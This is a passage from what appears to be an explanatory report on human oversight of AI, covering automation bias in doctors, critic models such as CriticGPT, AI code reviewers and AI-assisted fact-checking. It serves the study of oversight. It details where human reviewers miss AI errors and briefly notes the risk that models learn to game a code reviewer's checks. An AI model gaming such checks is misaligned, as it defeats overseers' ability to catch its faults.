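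TsviBT also believes that returns increase with intelligence, so that raising someone's IQ from 130 to 160 helps the world much more than raising it from 100 to 130. TsviBT offers no measurement of this. The argument about rare talent is easier to check. On a bell curve, about one person in 32,000 has an IQ of 160 or more. If a random tenth of the population gained half a standard deviation, the number of such people would rise about 1.6 times. If 1% instead gained three standard deviations, it would rise about 50 times.

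The calculation is sound, but it matters only if alignment research lacks people with such rare intelligence. By the same bell curve, the United States already has about 11,000 people with an IQ of 160 or more, and recruiting some of them into the field would take months rather than decades. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that the problem needs people smarter than any of them, a claim nobody can test in advance.

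Weak methods matter more for ordinary oversight, because a laboratory that has to review thousands of outputs this month benefits from a small improvement in all its reviewers, even if none of them becomes a genius. TsviBT acknowledges that a weak method for adults could reach working researchers much sooner than anything that starts with an embryo, and would welcome one that worked.

### Values, safety and fairness

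Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" because even the smartest people share everyone else's basic social motives. They accept that a small group of enhanced people in charge of building superintelligence might try to seize power. They propose choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and placing them in institutions with good incentives. If embryos are enhanced, however, nobody can check for altruism until the child has grown up. The child may also have no interest in AI, and would have every right to choose other work.

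The safety of selection is uncertain too. Carmi Lab warns that choosing embryos for IQ may unknowingly select for health risks, because the genetic tendency toward higher IQ is correlated with risks of autism and anorexia. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, the embryo-testing company Herasight found that such trade-offs are rare and that selecting against one disease often lowers the risk of others. But Herasight has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and any trade-offs could become more serious with the much larger changes that strong enhancement requires. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said there was not enough evidence that polygenic screening is safe or effective for clinics to offer it. The society considers selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

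Embryo selection also requires IVF, which is expensive and carries some health risks for the mother. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. TsviBT thinks enhancement would spread power more evenly, but only if it were widely available. A subsidy could cover the cost of IVF, but Carmi Lab reports that current genetic scores for IQ work considerably worse in people without European ancestry, so those families would gain less from the same procedure.

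## AI decision aids in medicine and other professions

A decision aid can help people who are already working, so nobody has to wait for a child to grow up. The aid recommends something, such as a likely diagnosis, and a person makes the final decision. Developers can rebuild the aid with each new AI model, so its benefit could in principle keep growing.

Researchers have tested many of these aids on doctors. A doctor deciding whether to accept an AI's diagnosis does much the same job as an overseer deciding whether to approve an AI's answer, so these trials are a reasonable guide to how well human oversight works.

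### Helping the person or beating the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, by an effect size of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But people working with the AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

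The first number, 0.64, matters when a person has to make the decision anyway. If the law requires a doctor to sign off on every diagnosis, the hospital wants to know whether the doctor does better with the aid. By the earlier conversion, 0.64 equals about 127 Elo points, or 15 months of AI progress at 100 points a year. That is roughly three times the effect of methylphenidate.

The second comparison tests for complementarity, so it matters to someone who could leave the decision to the AI, such as a laboratory deciding whether to keep people in its review process.

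That comparison came out differently under different conditions:

| Condition | Effect against the better of human and AI |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI when alone | 0.46 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |

The result for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

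Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of people's ability relative to the AI's with another team's experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

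Some arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose the AI is right on a share a of items. The person overrules a share s of its right answers and replaces a share c of its wrong answers with right ones. The person improves on the AI only if

(1 − a) × c > a × s

If a reviewer mistakenly overrules 5% of an AI's right answers, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer must correct to break even rises with the AI's accuracy. That share is only 12% when the AI is right 70% of the time, but 45% at 90% accuracy and almost 100% at 95%. At 96%, even a reviewer who corrected every error would make the results worse overall.

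The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the much smaller set of 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

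The first number is slightly lower than it was in 2024, although it should have risen if decision aids were helping more over time. This is weak evidence against a growing gain, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and researchers may give newer models harder tasks. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, people have not yet become obviously better at using AI, even though AI has improved a lot.

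### Trials with doctors

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with a language model. The model barely helped the doctors who used it, but working alone it did far better than they did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues thought a better way for doctors and models to work together might fix this. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), they gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and pointed out where the two differed.

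In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an aid that also cites its sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the aid's answers with passages from guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own answers.

| Study | Doctors | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
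|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | 50 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

(Everett and colleagues' preprint gives the AI's score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The last figure for Chanda and colleagues comes from adding up the counts in their paper.)

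The doctors in the later studies gained a much larger share of the AI's potential benefit, but they did not outperform the AI in any of the three. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the remaining gap between them and the AI could be due to chance. Chanda and colleagues had no control group, so some of their doctors' improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

A 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. In the trial, 101 US generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for the kind of case they would normally refer to a specialist. Each doctor did two cases with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The plans were better with AI, but the assisted doctors still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

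The doctors often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have produced a higher score than either their actual plans or the suggestions GPT-5.4 gave them, so the doctors knew things that the AI had missed. However, the scoring may exaggerate their shortfall, because an AI grader often marked steps as missing when a plan implied them but didn't state them, and busy doctors are more likely than a chatbot to leave obvious steps unstated.

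A second AI could also do the reviewing instead of a human. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's plan worked 2.6 percentage points better than having it review its own, provided the final reviewer was a strong model.

All of these tests used written cases. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI that checked their notes and raised alerts. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this difference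 could easily be due to chance.

The AI did improve the officers' notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. These improvements may not have changed many outcomes because few patients were at risk of treatment failure. Another possible reason is that the officers often disregarded the AI. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 20% of the alerts, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases.

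According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a study of 227 radiologists found no average improvement with AI assistance because they, too, gave the AI's opinion too little weight.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Telling people to trust AI more would fix these cases but worsen over-reliance. Even diligent people can over-rely on AI. If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who carefully checks 20 answers will on average find one error, and the other 19 checks will seem like wasted effort. It is natural to check less after that, especially when other work is waiting. People may also adjust too little from the AI's answer (anchoring) or look mainly for evidence that supports it (confirmation bias).

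To measure over-reliance, researchers plant errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These were the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

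| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced reviewers corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. A laboratory that tested its reviewers only on ordinary work, where the AI is usually right, could therefore miss the difference between its best and worst reviewers. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the wrong advice, because it compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestions.

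*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to change their minds about whether the share was above or below 25%. Of these changes, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Time pressure didn't make the experts give in to the AI more often, but their errors were larger when they gave in under time pressure.

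Chanda and colleagues' results look much worse for the aid after splitting the questions by whether it was right. From the counts in their paper:

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| Aid wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |

By the earlier conversion, the doctors gained about 117 Elo points across all the questions but lost about 133 on those the aid got wrong. The same pattern appeared in the invented ten-item example and in the committees that Shi and colleagues studied.

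The aid's citations seem to have strongly influenced whether doctors abandoned correct answers. When doctors had the right answer and the aid didn't, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the aid, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without showing that it's correct. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers came with convincing citations, so some questions may have been more confusing. But doctors may have relied on the citations instead of using them to check the aid's answers.

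Warning people about automation bias isn't enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy, even though all of them had completed 20 hours of AI training. Article 14 of the EU AI Act nevertheless depends on overseers not trusting AI too much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

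### Judging first, and weighing alternatives

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the drone experiments by Baker and colleagues, a short delay before the AI's suggestion seemed to work extremely well. The medical evidence is less favourable. The doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues and the pathology experts all answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's.

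Everett and colleagues tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher. However, the AI was usually right in this trial, so anything that made doctors rely on it more would tend to raise their scores. The trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

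It also revealed, unexpectedly, that the AI tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses when given them first. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list matched the doctor's that closely 3% of the time. A second opinion that copies the first adds very little, so the human's answer should be hidden from the AI as well.

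Another remedy is to withhold the recommendation and give arguments for and against several answers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants chose which legal provision a post violated, such as the ban on hate speech or the ban on inciting crime. One group worked without AI. A second saw a single recommended provision with a short explanation, and a third saw arguments for and against the possible provisions. For each person with AI help, the researchers planted an error in the advice on one of two illegal posts.

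| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments raised accuracy on the planted errors by 28 percentage points, even though the AI argued more strongly for the wrong provision. That gain equals about 210 Elo points, or about two years of AI progress at 100 points a year. The arguments added about half a minute per post. With them, accuracy was slightly lower when the AI was right, though this could be due to chance.

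If both differences are real, the better design depends on how often the AI is wrong. Showing reviewers arguments for and against gives higher overall accuracy when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Above that, a single recommendation gives higher accuracy, because the AI makes too few errors for the gain on those cases to outweigh the small loss on the rest. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would therefore switch back to single recommendations as its AI improved, and its reviewers would catch fewer of the remaining errors.

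People were most easily misled when the AI suggested a provision close to the right one, and were much better at rejecting a completely irrelevant one. Stronger AI systems presumably make fewer absurd mistakes, so a larger share of their errors may be the kind that people miss. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and trained content moderators might need less help.

A third approach is to divide the work instead of having the person and the AI answer the same question. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results than the others, measured against both people alone and the better of the two. Other differences between the experiments could explain this. The radiologist study led one of its researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, to propose that the AI handle the scans it is confident about and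 doctors handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This would save doctors' time, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

### Losing the skill to check

Even an aid that works well could weaken its users' own judgement over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI in the three months afterwards.

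The doctors were experienced, so a drop of six percentage points within months is worrying. But the comparison was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres were also much busier after the AI arrived, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total, so the doctors may have been rushed rather than less skilled. The study can't show whether the effect would fade if they stopped using the AI.

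Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which they asked 52 programmers, mostly in junior jobs, to complete tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, an effect size of about 0.74. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most.

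This experiment measured a failure to learn rather than the loss of an existing skill, and participants took the quiz right after a single session, so it provides little evidence about effects over a year. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without it, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked questions may have been more eager to learn.

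An organisation could watch for both problems by regularly testing its reviewers without AI on work with known errors and tracking whether their performance falls.

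## AI-written critiques of code

A critic is an AI model that points out faults in another model's output. Checking a reported fault is a smaller task for the overseer than judging a diagnostic aid's answer is for a doctor, but the overseer still has to decide whether the work as a whole is good enough.

### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI first tried AI-written critiques on summaries of stories and articles. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on human-written critiques. They then asked readers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some readers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model and could copy and edit any of them for their own lists.

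Readers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults. Some of these could have been false alarms, so the researchers also tested summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writers then checked what the readers had found:

| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
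| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The rise from 27% to 45% equals about 138 Elo points by the earlier conversion, or 16 to 17 months of AI progress at 100 points a year. This figure deserves more weight than a gain in overall accuracy, because every summary was flawed and readers could not score well by approving them. The critiques raised false alarms from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, but only because the lists were longer. They barely changed how long people took.

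Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Critiques must improve in this way if their benefit to human overseers is to grow with model size. However, a critique is little help to a human reader unless it explains the problem, and the models were less reliable at explaining flaws than at detecting that a summary was flawed. This gap showed no sign of closing in larger models.

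The task was also easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, so the experiment could not show whether critiques help with work that people struggle to judge.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI moved on to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built a critic called CriticGPT from GPT-4, which is now long out of date. CriticGPT read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, quoted the suspicious parts of the code and commented on each one.

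Training a critic with human feedback requires people to judge which of several critiques is best. But someone who hasn't noticed a bug can't tell that a critique missed it. OpenAI solved this by paying contractors to insert bugs into the code themselves.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that makes several separate empty lists. A contractor changed it to a version that looks almost the same but creates one list under several names, so that editing one changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

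The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each critique on a seven-point scale for whether it caught the planted bug, missed anything serious, or raised trivial or made-up problems, and for how good it was overall. OpenAI used the overall ratings to train a reward model and the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

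Planting the bugs seems to have been essential. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

The last step was a search. A critique that makes more complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. For each answer, the system generated 28 critiques, forcing the model to quote parts of the code and comment on them. It then picked the critique with the highest value of

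reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which are more complete but contain more invented problems. OpenAI could therefore adjust this trade-off by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. At the usual setting, critiques quoted four passages on average.

### People, the critic and the team

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test. They could run the code and look things up. A review typically took about 50 minutes, which is long given that the answers were usually short. If a typical answer had 40 lines, reviewing 1,000 lines at the same pace would take about 21 hours.

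In the assisted condition, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft, which they could edit, cut or add to. The results were in this order:

| | Bugs caught | Completeness | Invented problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more than people alone | Much higher than people alone | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

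Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. For bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, they preferred CriticGPT's critique overall to an unassisted person's 62.8% of the time, and the team's 60.4% of the time. The small difference between these rates could easily be due to chance. A 60.4% preference equals about 73 Elo points, or nearly nine months at 100 points a year, although the preference partly reflects style.

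McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor results. The most important was that the contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find.

They add that some people could surely outperform the critic, and that these contractors were representative of OpenAI's raters rather than the best available. Stronger programmers might have narrowed the gap considerably, but the experiment didn't test this.

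The natural bugs were also a biased sample. Each was in the test because a person had already caught it, so bugs that people never notice were missing.

### The human as a filter

Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems. Their measurable contribution was therefore to filter out false comments. Records of their edits fit this explanation, since the contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own.

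When few of an AI critic's comments are false, a human reviewer who filters them can make the critique worse. Suppose a reviewer deletes two-thirds of the false comments and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. If 300 of every 1,000 comments are false, the reviewer removes 200 false comments and 35 true ones. If only 10 are false, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, removes about seven false comments and 50 true ones.

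A laboratory could keep the filter useful by making the critic more sensitive as it improves, so that it also flags less likely bugs for people to check. If this turns up one more real bug for every 20 false alarms, and each false alarm takes three minutes to dismiss, finding the extra bug takes an hour of a reviewer's time. An hour is little time to spend catching a bug that would have deleted a customer database, but a lot for one that would have misaligned a button.

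The experiment may also have encouraged people to edit the critic's list more than search for bugs themselves, because contractors started from a finished draft. People could instead write their own list before seeing the critic's and then merge the two. If a person catches 30% of bugs and the critic catches 80%, and their misses are unrelated, the merged list would contain 86%. This would take more time, and it would help only if people find bugs that the critic doesn't.

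Reviewers who start from the same critic may also make more similar mistakes. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings, and training amplifies such errors.

### Tests beyond planted bugs

CriticGPT also helped find work to recheck. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of them.

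These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the critic selected the answers in the first group. But that selection is useful if people can recheck only a fraction of the data.

A harder test produced a mostly negative result. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult competition problem, without running any code. An early version of the critic, which lacked the search step, didn't significantly improve their choices.

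This test is closer to an overseer's job than a count of reported bugs, because it measured whether people reached the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many attempts at each problem to find a correct solution but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. More computing power might help the critic, so the result is weak evidence against critics in general. It does show that a critic can do well on planted bugs and still not help people with a difficult decision.

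The purpose of the project was to produce a better chatbot, but OpenAI didn't test whether training on critic-assisted ratings would do so. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data. The experiments also left out large programs with many files, as well as bugs spread over many lines. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) concedes that even an expert with a critic may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex answer.

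### AI reviewers in daily use

By December 2025, less than 18 months after the CriticGPT paper, OpenAI had an AI code reviewer in large-scale use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI systems were producing more code than people could check thoroughly. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that the system reviewed over 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) a day. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw a single snippet, this reviewer can read the rest of the program and run code. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer worked much better with access to the whole program than when it saw only the changes.

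Anthropic's code review tool uses several AI agents to look for bugs in parallel, then checks each suspected bug to remove false alarms. People still decide whether to approve the code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that a review takes about 20 minutes on average. The tool reported problems in 84% of the company's pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, and in 31% of those with under 50. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool.

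Companies and researchers have measured the quality of AI code review comments in different ways. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a figure from the appliance maker Beko.

| Reviewer | What the researchers or company counted | Result |
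|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal use | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |
| OpenAI, internal use | Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
| Beko | Automated comments that developers resolved | 73.8% |
| CodeRabbit | Reviews that developers accepted | 36.4% |
| CodeRabbit | Reviews that developers rejected | 56.3% |

Anthropic's figure is the best sign that AI critics can nearly stop reporting faults that don't exist. It may understate the error rate, though, because a bad comment isn't counted as an error if the engineer ignores it without marking it. CodeRabbit did much worse. Developers rejected 35.8% of its reports of functional defects as invalid, so people who use a reviewer like that still have many false reports to filter out. Its acceptance rate was rising over time, however.

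A high acceptance rate for review comments doesn't prove that a reviewer is finding real bugs. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* points out that a developer can close a comment, or apply the suggested edit, without fixing the underlying problem. A comment can also lead to an unnecessary code change.

None of these figures measure how many faults the reviewers miss. That requires testing them on code with known defects, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested the AI reviewer in GitHub Copilot this way. Copilot, a coding assistant, has carried out 60 million reviews, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026). Two AI coding agents, built on Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, received Copilot's comments on pull requests that broke a project's rules. The comments didn't significantly increase how often the agents repaired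 the defects. On pull requests with nothing wrong, each agent made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs.

Having a person discard the needless comments would have improved those results, but it would not have revealed the defects that Copilot missed. The test was small, and the researchers ran Copilot without custom instructions, which teams can use to supply their own rules. Copilot might have done better with them.

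Missed faults are partly a design choice. ZenML reports that OpenAI tuned its reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed more bugs, so that developers would keep trusting it. This is sensible for busy programmers, but it means that a review reporting no bugs is weaker evidence that the code is safe.

The missed faults may also be ones the AI author was likely to make. Trębacz said OpenAI's reviewer and its code writer were part of the same model, which makes shared blind spots a particular concern. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much, and that models may learn to game its checks.

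### What is left for people to review

Critics change which parts of the work people focus on. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools were widely available. Among those who had reviewed code since before AI began writing it, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards broader matters such as design and the purpose of a change, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem.

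Supplying knowledge that the AI critic lacks is a more promising role for people than deleting its false comments. A critic can establish that a discount applies correctly to every order, but it may lack the information that the company meant the discount only for new customers. People keep this advantage only while they know things that nobody has written down for the AI. Some developers in the study were already documenting such knowledge for their tools to use.

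Developers generally liked AI review. In the survey, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. These are opinions, and CriticGPT's trial on competition problems showed that critiques can look helpful without leading to better decisions. People who used AI for reviewing also didn't find it easier to keep up with the code awaiting review, possibly because the most overloaded people were the first to adopt it.

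Meta now approves some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of each change, sends low-risk ones to an AI reviewer and automated checks, and approves those that pass. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. This suggests that Meta can identify changes that need little human attention, which would leave reviewers more time for the rest. It doesn't show that the system reviews code better than people do, because the system had picked these changes for being low-risk.

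### Helping people judge a critique

An overseer who receives a critique has to decide whether to believe it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of those asked about AI comments on code they reviewed said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. One interviewee opened the code at the exact place a comment referred to, then either reached their own conclusion or asked the AI follow-up questions. CriticGPT's quotations similarly helped reviewers check its critiques by narrowing the search to a few lines.

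This works less well when someone has thousands of critiques to assess. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) built a tool for a related problem, in which AI models answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. Automated measures score the explanations, but the scores can be wrong. One measure turns an explanation's claims about a picture into yes-or-no questions, has another AI answer them from the picture, and reports the share answered yes. If that AI misreads the picture, a good explanation gets a bad score.

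The tool plots the scores for the whole collection and lets people pick out unusual cases, such as explanations that do well on one measure and badly on another. They can then open each case to see the picture, the explanation and the evidence behind the score. In a trial with 16 AI researchers and practitioners, participants identified more possible problems when using the tool than when using a spreadsheet-style display, though some preferred the simpler display for examining single cases.

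Finding more possible problems doesn't necessarily mean finding more real ones, so Saunders and colleagues checked their readers' lists against flaws that the writers had hidden. People may also judge the scores by a circular standard. One practitioner whom Hossain and colleagues interviewed before building the tool said they trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement. Someone who does that will tend to dismiss the score when it could have corrected them.

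## AI help for fact-checkers and safety raters

Checking a factual claim can be easier than checking a program, because someone may already have published the answer. But it is tedious, and chatbots make far more claims than people can look up. Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker and tested whether human raters could add anything to it. Two later studies tried similar methods on other tasks, including spotting deceptive AI systems, and had much less success.

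### Sending doubtful answers to people

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the DeepMind team had results, Bridgers (2024) explained that questions of fact have more objective answers than questions of preference, so it is easier to measure whether raters are improving. The experiment was a form of sandwiching.

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. One typical claim was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

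The AI fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now long outdated. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The confidence score was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. For example, if 33 runs are usable and 20 of them rate a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence.

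Several people rated each sentence, and taking their majority vote raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, which was still below the AI's 87.7%. The researchers then set a threshold. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and the human majority's verdict otherwise. (The percentages in the first row below follow from the other figures.)

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
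|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People judged about 30 more of the 280 doubtful sentences correctly than the AI did, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Routing these sentences to people worked because they were much harder for the AI but only somewhat harder for people.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also did better than the AI alone.

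A more serious limitation, as with the similar proposal for radiologists, is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and its confidence was above the threshold for roughly 125 of them, so no person would have checked more than half of its errors.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could also help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They compared ten separate groups of raters, one without help and nine with different kinds of help. One group saw only the AI's search results, and another saw these plus the quotes it had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

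This is how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| Help | All | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
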